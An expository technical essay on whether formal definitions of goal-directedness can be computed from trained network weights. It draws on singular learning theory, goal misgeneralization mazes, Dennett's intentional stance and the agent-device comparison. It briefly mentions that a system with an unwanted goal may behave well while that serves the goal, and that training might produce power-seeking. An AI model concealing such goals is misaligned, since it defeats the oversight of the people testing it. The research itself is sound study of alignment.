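# Which formal definitions of goal-directedness can be computed from trained weights

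## Goal-directedness, trained weights and what each definition takes as input

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system acts to bring about a particular outcome. People readily attribute it to animals and each other, more hesitantly to thermostats, and increasingly to artificial neural networks. Engineers train a network rather than specifying its behaviour in advance. A training procedure adjusts the network's weights, a long list of numbers, until the network does well on its training data. None of these numbers is labelled as a goal, so engineers have to find out some other way whether the network pursues one.

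Researchers have published several mathematical definitions of what it means for a system to pursue a goal. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, describes, among other things, how a network's errors change as its weights move away from their trained values. Whether anyone can compute the definitions with the theory's tools depends first on what each definition takes as input.

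### The mouse and the corner

A small example, common in this literature, is enough to define the terms. A mouse and a piece of cheese are in different cells of a grid. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 121 open cells inside a border of wall. The mouse moves one cell up, down, left or right, stays put if it runs into the wall, and has a limited number of moves to reach the cheese. This version simplifies the "Cheese in the Corner" environment from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which credits the idea to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger in 2019.

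The *environment* consists of the rules for how moves change the scene and the probability of each starting arrangement. An *environment model* is a description of the environment good enough to predict the outcome of any move. A *utility function*, or *reward*, gives each outcome a numerical score. Here, reaching the cheese scores 1, multiplied by a factor slightly below 1 for every extra step, and running out of time scores 0. A *policy* is the mouse's rule for choosing moves, which gives a probability for each of the four moves in every situation the mouse may observe. A policy's *regret* is the best achievable average reward minus the average reward the policy earns.

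Elliott and colleagues trained a neural network that takes a picture of this grid and returns a probability for each of the four actions. A policy for the grid could also be written as a table, with a row of four probabilities for each of the 121 × 120 = 14,520 arrangements of mouse and cheese. Here w stands for the network's weights, π_w is the policy it computes, and π_w(a | o) is the probability of action a on observation o. For a given architecture (the network's layers and connections), w determines π_w.

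A policy does not determine the weights that compute it. Suppose a unit multiplies its input x by a weight u, replaces any negative result with zero, and multiplies the result by a weight v, so that its output is v · max(0, ux). Multiplying u by any positive number and dividing v by the same number leaves the output unchanged for every x, so any network with such units has infinitely many weight settings that compute the same policy. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, gives this example in a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, and calls it the boring case. The interesting case is that different kinds of solution let the weights vary in different ways. If goal-directedness is a property of the policy, then a quantity that differs between two weight settings with the same policy must measure something else, or something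 in addition to goal-directedness.

Good training results also don't determine the policy. If the cheese is in the top-left corner in every training episode, training covers only 120 of the 14,520 arrangements. A policy that heads for the cheese and one that heads for the top-left corner can make the same moves and earn the same reward in all 120. If the cheese is instead in the opposite corner and the mouse starts in the middle, the two policies set off in opposite directions.

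In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they placed the cheese at random positions instead, the mouse still navigated competently to the corner. They distinguish the *intended objective*, which is the reward used in training, from the *behavioural objective*, which is the reward the policy appears to optimize afterwards. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right 5 × 5 cells. In some mazes this network goes to the cheese, and in others it ignores the cheese and goes to the corner. The same weights, about 3.5 million of them, produce behaviour consistent with seeking the cheese in one maze and seeking the corner in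 another, so a yes or no answer to whether the network seeks the cheese would misdescribe it.

### Ways of defining a goal

Much of the formal work builds on Daniel Dennett's suggestion that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two explanations of a system's behaviour, one as a *device* that follows an input–output rule and one as an *agent* that optimizes some function, and calculates the probability that the system is an agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), under which a policy is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that assuming it optimizes that function predicts its choices better than chance does. A third family, reward compressibility, measures how much more easily a policy arises from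 optimizing a reward than by accident. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) takes the probability that optimizing a randomly drawn reward produces the policy and divides it by the probability of drawing that policy at random. The causal family comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent as a system that would have adopted a different policy if its actions had produced different effects.

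None of these definitions, as stated, refers to the network's internal workings. Orseau and colleagues give an example where that looks like an advantage. A mechanical description of AlphaGo's policy network would be mostly a very long list of seemingly arbitrary weights, whereas its goal, winning at Go, takes a few words to state.

Other researchers look for goals inside the system. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) defines a goal as an internal representation that controls behaviour rationally and combines with knowledge about the world. This distinguishes goals from habits, which may control behaviour without being rational, and from desires, which may not affect behaviour at all. On that account, a mouse that has only learned "up or left" has something closer to a habit, while a mouse that represents the corner as a place to reach could use a new gap in a wall to get there. *A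 Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds two reasons for not relying on behaviour alone. An agent may fail at a task because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and a system with an unwanted goal may behave well as long as doing so serves that goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that a system's internals are the right place to look for its goals. The same goal can have radically different implementations, even within one system. Part of the goal may also lie outside the system. They imagine a mouse that searches for cheese but registers only that it is looking for something yellow. Its goal is cheese because the yellow thing in its surroundings is cheese, which inspecting the mouse would not reveal.

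### Four levels of input

So the definitions differ in what a person must know, or do, besides having the weights. Four levels cover the cases.

| Level | What the calculation uses | A question about the mouse at this level |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The weights alone, with the architecture | Which move does the network favour when the cheese lies in the bottom row? |
| (b) | The weights and the training data | How fast does regret on the training episodes rise as the weights change slightly? |
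| (c) | Also a candidate reward and an environment model | How much better than chance does "it is after the cheese" predict the moves? |
| (d) | Also interventions or retraining | Would training have produced other moves if "left" had carried the mouse right? |

At level (a), anyone with the weights can run the network on all 14,520 pictures, including those not used in training, and write out the whole policy. A goal concerns where the mouse ends up, but the resulting table doesn't record where the moves lead. That depends on the rules of the grid, which make "up" take the mouse one cell up.

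It is hard to tell from raw weights even which task a network has learned. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and used linear and non-linear classifiers to predict each network's task from its weights. Neither kind did better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, which is a stronger claim than the result supports. If the two tasks call for different answers on some inputs, anyone could tell the networks apart by running them on those inputs, so the weights do contain the information. The experiment does show that a general-purpose classifier may fail to extract it. Building a successful classifier would also have required hundreds of networks trained for the purpose on known tasks, so this approach needs level (d) to build, though only level (a) to use.

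Singular learning theory works mainly at level (b). Its standard quantities, such as the local learning coefficient (a measure of how complex a trained solution is), describe the loss (average error) near the trained weights, and the loss depends on the data. For a network that learns from reward, Elliott and colleagues use recorded episodes as the data and replace loss with regret. Reward therefore enters at level (b), but only as the score those episodes received. If the cheese was always in the corner, the records fit a reward for cheese and a reward for the corner equally well, so someone still has to choose which one to test.

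That choice moves a definition to level (c), which includes the agent–device comparison, MEG and the ratio of Xu and Rivera. Each needs a reward, or a range of possible rewards, and enough access to the environment to work out what pursuing them would look like. For example, a network that always heads for the corner has high MEG with respect to cheese in a grid where the cheese is always in the corner, because assuming that it seeks cheese predicts its moves well. If the cheese is scattered, the same assumption often predicts the wrong move, so the score falls even though the weights haven't changed. MacDermott and colleagues note that even two almost identical policies can receive arbitrarily different scores if they differ in their first move and so spend their time in different parts of the environment.

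"Computable from weights" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that the weights alone determine the answer, which is false for MEG. It could also mean that, once the environment and the reward are given, the weights are all one needs to know about the network. This is true for MEG, since the weights determine the policy.

Even this weaker reading fails for the causal definition. If someone alters the grid so that "left" moves the mouse right, a network with fixed weights and no memory of earlier moves still chooses "left" in the same situations as before. It learns to choose differently if it is retrained in the altered grid. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent and say that the learned policy generally is not one, and a complete description of the final weights doesn't include the training process.

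### Why researchers put the question to the weights

The interest in weights comes from an argument about AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) observe in *You Are What You Eat* that most current alignment methods work by changing the data, for example by fine-tuning on chosen examples or training on human preferences or against written principles. The data shape the network's internal structure, meaning the algorithms and representations that form during training, and this structure determines how the network behaves in new situations. Hoogland (2025) points out in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* that two networks can reach the same loss in different ways, and that two networks that behave identically in training can behave differently in use. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that testing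 alone cannot give assurance about a widely deployed system, and that alignment requires understanding how data shape structure and how structure determines behaviour.

They add that flawless data might not be enough. In Watanabe's theory, learning can favour a simpler but less accurate solution over a more accurate and complex one while data are limited. A network might then settle on a simplification of what its designers wanted, even though the intended behaviour fits the data best. The theory proves this for an idealized form of learning, and the evidence that it extends to ordinary training comes from experiments with small models. They also give a reason not to expect much from level (a). They quote Watanabe's remark that in networks of this kind the role of a parameter is not uniquely determined, so checking the parameters cannot reveal whether the model has learned what its designer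 intended.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider two objections: trial and error may continue to be enough, and the understanding they want may be out of reach. They answer the first by analogy with the steam engine, which engineers improved by trial and error until higher pressures caused fatal accidents and made a theory of heat necessary. The analogy makes their view plausible but doesn't prove it. Langosco and colleagues provide some evidence that trial and error can work. Their agent had learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, and placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. But they already knew which shortcut to correct, and nobody knows all the shortcuts a large system has learned. On the second objection, Murfet told AXRP in 2024 that the story of how the theory would help with alignment did not yet have much support.

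None of this establishes that goals are among the structures the theory's tools can detect. *Patterning* (2026), which proposes choosing training data to produce particular internal structures, says the method could limit the formation of instrumental goals such as power-seeking if those goals correspond to identifiable structures. The evidence so far concerns other kinds of structure. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) measured how a small language model responds to slight changes in its data and found 510 interpretable clusters, which reflect regularities of language and patterns peculiar to the dataset. For agents, Elliott and colleagues propose measuring the same sort of response while varying the reward or the starting arrangement, which for the mouse would mean moving some of the cheese.

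## What singular learning theory measures around trained weights

The response that Elliott and colleagues propose to measure is a property of a probability distribution over weights, and so are the theory's other quantities. This distribution, the *posterior*, is

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w)) φ(w).

Here w is one setting of all the network's weights, and L(w) is its loss, the average error on data from a given distribution. The number of training examples is n. The inverse temperature, β, is a positive number that sets how heavily the loss counts. The prior, φ(w), is the probability density of w before any data come in. The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side must be divided by its integral over all weights so that the probabilities add up to 1. With actual data, L_n(w), the average error over the n examples, replaces L(w).

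The version with L_n is Bayes' rule when β = 1 and the error on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. In *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, Wang and Yang (2026) use the more general *Gibbs posterior*, in which any measure of error can serve as the loss.

The exponential turns small differences in loss into large differences in probability. If two settings have the same prior density and their losses differ by 0.01, then at nβ = 1,000 the one with lower loss is e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable. Engineers don't train networks by drawing weights from this distribution, so the claim that ordinary training favours the same solutions remains a hypothesis, as *Patterning* acknowledges. Whether the hypothesis is true matters less for studying how the posterior spreads out around the weights w₀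 of a network that is already trained.

### The local learning coefficient

That depends on how much room there is near w₀ at low loss. Suppose w₀ is a local minimum, so that no nearby setting has a lower loss, and let K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀) be the rise in loss on moving to w. Watanabe found how the volume of nearby settings with K ≤ ε shrinks as the tolerance ε goes to zero:

Vol{K ≤ ε} ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

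Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, call the exponent λ at w₀ the *local learning coefficient* (LLC) and the whole number m its *multiplicity*. At small tolerances, λ affects the volume far more than the positive constant c or the logarithm does. A lower λ means that a larger volume of weights near w₀ falls within the tolerance.

For a model with two weights, u and v, and K = u² + v², the settings with K ≤ ε fill a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. With d weights and a loss that rises quadratically in every direction, the same argument gives λ = d/2, the value classical statistics uses for every model with d parameters.

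If K = (u + v)² instead, the data constrain only the sum of the two weights, so raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The region K ≤ ε is then the diagonal strip |u + v| ≤ √ε. Inside a fixed neighbourhood, the strip's length hardly changes as ε shrinks, while its width is proportional to √ε. Its area therefore scales roughly as √ε, which gives λ = 1/2.

For a single weight with K = u⁴, K is below ε when u is between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. The second derivative of this loss is zero at u = 0, as it would be if the weight had no effect. The LLC distinguishes the two cases, because a weight with no effect contributes 0 instead of 1/4. Wang and Yang define λ by integrating K^s against the prior and finding the largest s at which the integral diverges; λ is the negative of that s. With a uniform prior between −1 and 1, the integral is 1/(4s + 1), which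 diverges at s = −1/4, so λ is again 1/4.

The logarithm in the volume law appears when flat directions cross. If K = u²v², the loss is zero along both axes. In the square [−1, 1]², the region where |uv| ≤ √ε has area 4√ε(1 + ½ log 1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

Two weight settings with the same policy can have different LLCs, so the LLC cannot be a measure of the policy alone. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by u and then twice by v, and the correct output is always zero. Its loss is then proportional to u²v⁴, and it computes the same function whenever u = 0 or v = 0. Lau and colleagues give an LLC of 1/4 for the loss u²v⁴ where both weights are zero. Near u = 0, v = 1, the loss behaves like u², which gives an LLC of 1/2. Near u = 1, v = 0, it behaves like v⁴, which gives 1/4. The LLC measures how tightly the data constrain the weights around one particular way of computing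 the function.

Some differences between weight settings don't affect the LLC. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves it unchanged, which covers the case Murfet called boring, where one weight grows and another shrinks to compensate. But the LLC does depend on the data. A weight that affects the mouse's moves only when the cheese is in the bottom row contributes nothing to the LLC if the cheese is never there during training.

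The LLC also seems to reflect differences between models that don't show up in the training loss. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with various learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum (a setting that carries earlier updates forward). Most of the training losses fell to about zero, but higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum still gave a lower estimated LLC and higher test accuracy.

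### Free energy and the critical data size

At β = 1, the posterior probability of a region U of weights is proportional to Z(U), the integral of exp(−nL_n(w))φ(w) over U. The *free energy* of U is F(U) = −log Z(U), so regions with lower free energy are more probable.

A rough calculation shows how the LLC enters. Let w₀ be the best setting in U, and take the factor exp(−nL(w₀)) out of the integral. What remains is the integral of exp(−nK(w)). This is close to 1 where K is well below 1/n and close to 0 where K is well above it, so the integral is roughly the volume of settings with K ≤ 1/n. By the volume law, that is proportional to n^(−λ), leaving logarithms aside. Taking minus the logarithm of the product gives

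F(U) ≈ nL(w₀) + λ log n.

For K = u² + v², the integral over the whole plane is exactly π/n, which agrees with λ = 1. Watanabe's proof also accounts for the randomness of the data, which replaces L(w₀) with L_n(w₀). The approximation omits a smaller log log n term, which comes from the multiplicity, and a remainder that doesn't grow with n and includes the effect of the prior.

Now compare two regions, one around a simple solution with loss L₁ and coefficient λ₁, the other around a better but more complex solution with loss L₂ and coefficient λ₂. Write δL = L₁ − L₂ and δλ = λ₂ − λ₁, both positive. Then

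F₁ − F₂ ≈ n δL − δλ log n.

At small n the second term can be the larger, in which case the simple solution is more probable. As n grows the first term overtakes it, and the crossover comes at the critical data size n*, where

n*/log n* = δλ/δL.

Suppose the complex solution has a loss lower by 0.01 and an LLC higher by 50. Then n*/log n* = 5,000, and n* is about 54,500. (The equation has another root just above 1, but the formula applies only for large n.) The change is abrupt, with the simple solution more probable by a factor of about e^41 at 50,000 examples and the complex one more probable by about e^50 at 60,000. These figures leave out the smaller terms, and Elliott and colleagues note that a different prior can delay a transition or remove it.

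If the two solutions have equal loss, n δL is zero and the one with the lower LLC is more probable at every large n. When the cheese is always in the corner and error is measured by regret, seeking the cheese and seeking the corner have equal loss. More data of the same kind would only strengthen the preference for the one with the lower LLC, and the formula doesn't show which one that is.

### Averages over nearby weights

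Researchers can use the posterior to compare regions, and also to average any function of the weights f(w), called an *observable*. To keep the average close to a trained network with weights w₀, they multiply the posterior by exp(−(γ/2)‖w − w₀‖²), which falls off with distance from w₀, and falls off faster when γ is larger. For example, if the observable is the probability that the network chooses "left" on one picture of the grid, the result is the average probability of "left" over networks close to the trained one.

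An observable f can depend on information that the posterior doesn't use. For example, someone could build the posterior from episodes scored for reaching the cheese, then average the reward that each nearby policy would earn for reaching the corner. Computing f for each setting of the weights would require the corner reward and some way to find out where the policy leads, and sampling from the posterior supplies neither.

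The LLC is itself an average of this kind. Near w₀, the integral of exp(−nβK) is proportional to (nβ)^(−λ). Minus the derivative of its logarithm with respect to nβ is the average of K under the posterior, so that average is λ/(nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives Lau and colleagues' estimator,

λ̂ = nβ (average of L_n(w) − L_n(w₀)),

which they use with β = 1/log n. In words, move the weights at random in the way the posterior prescribes, see how much the loss rises on average, and rescale. The rate at which such an average changes when the data change slightly is a *susceptibility*, the quantity that *Patterning* uses to choose training data.

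The *weight-refined LLC* applies the volume law to one component of a network, such as a single layer. It freezes every weight outside the component at its trained value and measures how fast the volume of the component's low-loss settings shrinks. A value of 0 means small changes to the component don't change the loss.

The LLCs of the components need not add up to the LLC of the network. They can add up to more. With K = (u + v)², freezing v at 0 leaves u², so each weight has an LLC of 1/2 on its own, and so does the pair. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) describes a case where they add up to less. A model outputs a + b − ab, and training has set both a and b to 1. With b frozen at 1, the output is 1 for any value of a, so a has an LLC of 0, and by symmetry so does b. If a moves by u and b by v,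 the output becomes 1 − uv, the squared error is u²v², and the pair has an LLC of 1/2. Each weight is a backup for the other, so the output stays at 1 if one of them is set to zero and falls to 0 only if both are. If two components each fully encoded the same goal, measuring them one at a time could miss it in the same way.

### Regret in place of loss

Applying this to an agent requires a loss that measures how well a policy does. When a network learns from labelled examples, the examples don't depend on its weights, so we can compute L_n(w) for a new w by running the new network on the same examples. But the mouse's episodes depend on the policy that produced them. If the recorded mouse always went up, we can't use its average reward to estimate how well a mouse that goes left would do.

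Elliott and colleagues deal with this by reweighting the records. A *trajectory* τ is the full sequence of situations, observations and actions in an episode. Its regret is g(τ) = V(s₀) − r(τ), where r(τ) is the reward it earned and V(s₀) is the best average reward attainable from its starting situation s₀. Let q_w(τ) be the probability that the policy with weights w produces τ, and let w_i be the weights that produced the recorded trajectory τ_i. The estimated regret of a candidate w is the average over all n records of

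[q_w(τ_i) / q_{w_i}(τ_i)] · g(τ_i).

The ratio, or *importance weight*, raises the contribution of trajectories that the candidate would produce more often than the recorded policy did, and lowers that of the rest. Averaged over all the records that could have been collected, the estimate G_n(w) equals the true regret G(w). Elliott and colleagues replace the loss with G_n, which gives a posterior proportional to exp(−nβG_n(w))φ(w). They justify the exponential by a correspondence from control theory in which an outcome's probability falls exponentially with its cost.

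At first sight the ratio calls for a model of the environment, because the probability of a trajectory depends on how the world responds to each action. Written out, q_w(τ) is the probability of the starting situation multiplied, for each step, by the probability of the action given the observation, the probability of the next situation given the action, and the probability of the next observation. Only the action probabilities depend on the weights. The other factors are the same in the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel, and the ratio becomes

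π_w(a₁ | o₀) π_w(a₂ | o₁) … / π_{w_i}(a₁ | o₀) π_{w_i}(a₂ | o₁) …

Suppose the floor is slippery and each move succeeds with probability 0.8. The recorded policy chose "up" and "left" with probability 0.5 each, and the candidate chooses them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. In one recorded episode the mouse went up, up and left, and every move succeeded. The candidate would produce these moves with probability (0.9 × 0.8)(0.9 × 0.8)(0.1 × 0.8), and the recorded policy with probability (0.5 × 0.8)³. The factors of 0.8 cancel, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 0.081/0.125 = 0.648, and it can be computed without knowing how slippery the floor is.

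The calculation still needs the rewards, which don't cancel because g(τ) multiplies the ratio and appears only once. It also needs the trajectories, which supply the observations on which to compare the two policies. They also record what followed each action, which a transition model would otherwise have to provide. Finally, the calculation needs V(s₀), the best attainable reward. In the grid, V(s₀) follows from the length of the shortest path to the cheese, but in general finding it means solving the environment, so the definition of regret again requires some knowledge of the environment.

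Reweighting requires the recorded policy to give some probability to every trajectory that the candidate could produce. The weights can also become extreme, because the ratios multiply at every step. If a candidate gives probability 0.6 to each of 64 recorded actions to which the old policy gave 0.5, that one trajectory gets a weight of about 117,000. The estimate is therefore most useful for policies close to the recorded one. Finally, the transition probabilities cancel only if both policies act in the same environment. If someone rewired the grid so that "left" moved the mouse right, the numerator and denominator would contain different transition probabilities, and the ratio would again depend on them.

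Elliott and colleagues prove that the free energy formula holds for this posterior, with regret in place of loss and λ taken from the volume law for regret. As before, the critical data size n* then satisfies n*/log n* = δλ/δG. They used the grid with the mouse to test the resulting prediction that regret should fall in steps while the LLC rises.

The main assumption is that g(τ) ≥ 0 for every trajectory that some policy could produce, meaning that no episode earns more than the best average from its starting point. This holds if each action has only one possible outcome, because a policy could then repeat any successful episode every time. Random outcomes can violate it. If the cheese disappears half the time whatever the mouse does, the best average from a neighbouring cell is 0.5, but an episode in which the cheese stays earns 1, so its regret is −0.5. The slippery floor could violate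 it too, even though the cancellation works there, because a mouse that happened not to slip would beat the average. Random starting arrangements don't violate it, since V(s₀) takes the start into account. The theorem also requires that some setting of the weights computes an optimal policy.

A further condition applies at a local minimum that isn't the best solution overall. When the weights move slightly away from w₀, each trajectory's contribution to the estimated regret changes by a random amount, and the average square of that change must be at most a fixed multiple of the rise in true regret. For the best solutions, this follows from the main assumption. At other local minima it must be checked, and the critical data size always involves one of these because it compares a better solution with a worse one.

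The proof also requires that episodes have a maximum length, that the weights lie in a bounded region, and that the policy be an analytic function of the weights, which roughly means that a power series describes it near every point. Networks with smooth activation functions satisfy this last condition, but units that replace negative numbers with zero violate it because they have a kink. Elliott and colleagues use such units in their experiments, so the experiments test the theory slightly outside its proven range. The theorem also concerns only the limit of large n. Wang and Yang derive finite-sample bounds that depend on λ, but they assume independent examples from one fixed distribution, and a policy that changes during training doesn't produce episodes that meet this assumption.

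### Drawing weights from the posterior

Nobody can calculate these averages exactly for a typical network. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the only known exact method for the LLC uses resolution of singularities, a technique from algebraic geometry that is intractable in general. Researchers draw sample weights instead, usually by *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD). Starting at w₀, each step changes the weights by

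−(η/2) [nβ ∇L_batch(w) + γ(w − w₀)] + noise,

where η is the step size and ∇L_batch(w) is the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data. The first term in the brackets moves the weights downhill, the second pulls them back towards w₀, and the noise, a random number of variance η for each weight, keeps them moving about. After discarding the early steps, the researcher averages the loss, or any other observable, over the remaining ones. For each saved network, Elliott and colleagues ran five such chains of 6,000 steps, at a cost of about five hours on a graphics processor.

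No theorem guarantees that the draws come from the posterior. As Hitchcock and Hoogland explain, the existing proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the minimum. Even a *deep linear network*, which multiplies its input by two or more matrices in turn, exceeds that limit. Without batches, the chain provably diverges under such growth. In practice, chains that start at a minimum can still give useful local results. The LLCs of deep linear networks are known, so Hitchcock and Hoogland used these networks, with up to about 100 million parameters, to test five sampling methods. The most accurate was a form of SGLD that adapts the step size for each weight to the size of its recent gradients, and Elliott and colleagues use a sampler of this type. Why this form of SGLD works is still an open problem.

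Using batches also means the estimator is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) therefore compared SGLD with a slower method that accepts or rejects each proposed step to sample correctly. The two methods agreed on a network with two hidden layers of 20 units, for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This is reassuring for small networks, but the settings still have to be chosen. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) tried many step sizes and temperatures, discarded the combinations that diverged, and looked for a range of step sizes over which the estimate stayed the same.

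The chain's settings are harder to choose when the loss is regret. Elliott and colleagues warn that, with unsuitable settings, a chain may find better policies than the one at w₀ and in effect continue training the network. It may also drift to policies no better than a generic one, or stay so close to w₀ that noise hides the rise in regret. Drifting too far is a worse problem for agents than for networks trained on labels, because the usual loss for labelled data has no upper limit and still carries information far from w₀, whereas regret levels off once the policy is useless.

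In November 2026 Ji and colleagues examined how far SGLD draws move from the trained weights of Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They ran SGLD with the reference software's standard settings on five components and on the whole model, at four points in training. After 160 steps, the typical displacement was about three times the typical size of the weights at the smaller step size and about seven times at the larger. None of the 48 chains ended within the region where the model's predictions stayed roughly the same. In at least 21 of the 24 conditions, the chain had partly trained the model on the batch and lowered its loss, so the estimated LLC was negative, which a true LLC cannot be.

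Strengthening the pull towards w₀ doesn't solve the problem. Ji and colleagues calculate that keeping the draws inside the region would take a γ of about 700,000, compared with the standard 100. At that strength, the draws reflect the pull and the noise, with almost no influence from the loss. Longer chains wouldn't help either, because they could move further from w₀. At γ = 100 the pull lets each weight stray by about 0.1 in flat directions, and the chains had moved only about 0.04 at the smaller step size. These results come from one model and one task, matching brackets, so they don't overturn the agreement found in small networks. But they mean that an estimate from a large model needs evidence that the sampled networks still behave like the trained one.

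Ji and colleagues' solution was to discard any draw outside the region. They then asked whether the estimate contained anything beyond ordinary curvature, which the *Fisher information* describes. This is a matrix that records how sharply the network's output probabilities change as the weights move in each direction. If the loss is exactly quadratic, with curvatures μ₁, μ₂ and so on, the estimated LLC is

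½ Σ nβr²μ_i / (1 + nβr²μ_i),

where r = 1/√γ is the distance that the pull allows each weight. A direction with curvature far above 1/(nβr²) adds about 1/2, and one with curvature far below it adds almost nothing. Inside the region this formula accounted for nearly the whole estimate. At the closest range the average loss was typically within 0.04% of the value that curvature alone predicts. Directions like the u⁴ example, which distinguish the LLC from a count of curved directions, therefore made almost no difference. The curvatures also ran from large to small without a gap, so the estimate kept growing as nβ increased. An LLC for a component of Pythia-1B is thus a count of directions stiffer than a chosen threshold, and it means little unless the threshold comes with it.

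The negative estimates point to a particular difficulty with measuring goals. The LLC is defined at a local minimum, and trained weights needn't be a minimum of a loss they weren't trained on. If a network heads for the corner, a small change to its weights may well bring it closer to seeking cheese, and then the LLC of the regret for cheese is undefined at those weights. Elliott and colleagues vary the starting arrangements and the discount for extra steps only within ranges that don't move the minima. Ji and colleagues avoid the problem by using a different loss, the divergence between a perturbed network's predictions and the trained network's, which is automatically at a minimum at the trained weights. Applying this loss to the mouse would require pictures of the grid but no rewards or trajectories. The resulting LLC would measure how tightly those pictures constrain the policy's present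 behaviour, regardless of what that behaviour achieves.

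## Explaining behaviour as an agent's or as a device's

People who ask what behaviour achieves are usually trying to predict it, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett based his account of belief and desire on that kind of prediction. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the *physical stance*, we apply the laws of nature to its parts. From the *design stance*, we follow its program and assume that nothing breaks down. From the *intentional stance*, we ask which move would be most rational, given the computer's goals and what it knows about the game. Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for their designers to predict from the physical or design stance, so an opponent did best to treat the machine as a player who wanted to win. We also take the intentional stance towards animals. If a mouse sees a cat at one hole and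 cheese at another, we can predict that it will go towards the cheese, even if we know nothing about its brain.

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes predicting an object's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett holds that if this procedure reliably predicts much of an object's behaviour, the object really has beliefs and desires. We can choose whether to use the procedure, but how well it works is an objective fact.

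The procedure also works on a lectern. If we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett excludes the lectern because this supposition doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict. Deciding whether something has goals therefore means comparing the intentional explanation with the alternatives, and Orseau and colleagues turn that comparison into a calculation.

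### Two classes of explanation

Orseau and colleagues describe an observer who sees a system receive observations x and return actions y. A *device* is a rule that gives the probability of the next action from the history so far. An *agent* is a utility function u combined with an environment model, which the observer uses to work out the actions that would yield the most utility. They present devices as the counterpart of the physical stance, although a rule such as "at a wall, turn right" involves no physics and is arguably closer to the design stance.

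The observer doesn't know which device or which goal to consider, and so averages over all of them:

M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x)  and  M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x).

Here w_d and w_u are prior weights, d(y | x) is the probability that device d gives to the recorded actions, and π_u(y | x) is the probability that an agent with utility function u would take them. If the observer starts with even odds between the two classes, Bayes' rule gives

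P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The prior weights favour short descriptions. Under Solomonoff's prior, a device whose program is ℓ bits long gets weight 2^(−ℓ), and the same rule can apply to utility functions. But any agent can be rewritten as a device whose program contains a planner and a goal. The planner adds the same length whatever the goal is, so the device description is longer than the agent description by at most that fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider the *speed prior*, which also lowers the weight of programs that take long to run. However, this prior penalises devices for the time they spend planning and does not penalise agents for the same computation, so everything may then look like an agent. They suggest compensating with a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) for utility functions, though the extra factor of 2 is an ad hoc correction whose size the theory does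 not determine.

Real agents make mistakes. The model agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε, choosing evenly if several are equally good, and otherwise picks evenly among the rest. Since the observer doesn't know ε, the model averages over every value from 0 to 1. When exactly one of four actions is best at each step, and the system takes it in T₊ of T steps, the result is

π_u = (1/3)^(T − T₊) / [(T + 1) · C(T, T₊)],

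where C(T, T₊) is the number of ways to choose T₊ steps out of T. Suppose a mouse makes ten moves and nine of them are the best move towards the cheese. The formula gives 1/3 × 1/11 × 1/10 = 1/330. Minus the natural logarithm of that probability is 5.8, and the unit is the *nat*. Guessing each move at random would cost 13.9 nats, so "it is after the cheese" is much the better explanation.

### Six walks through a maze

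Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that they steered through a small maze containing four coloured balloons. The agent class had four equally weighted goals, one for each balloon. The device class covered reactions to 24 contexts, each a combination of the last move and what lay directly ahead (a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons). The scores below are in nats, and lower is better.

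| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turned when it faced a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Headed for magenta, then switched to green | 64.49 | 30.30 |
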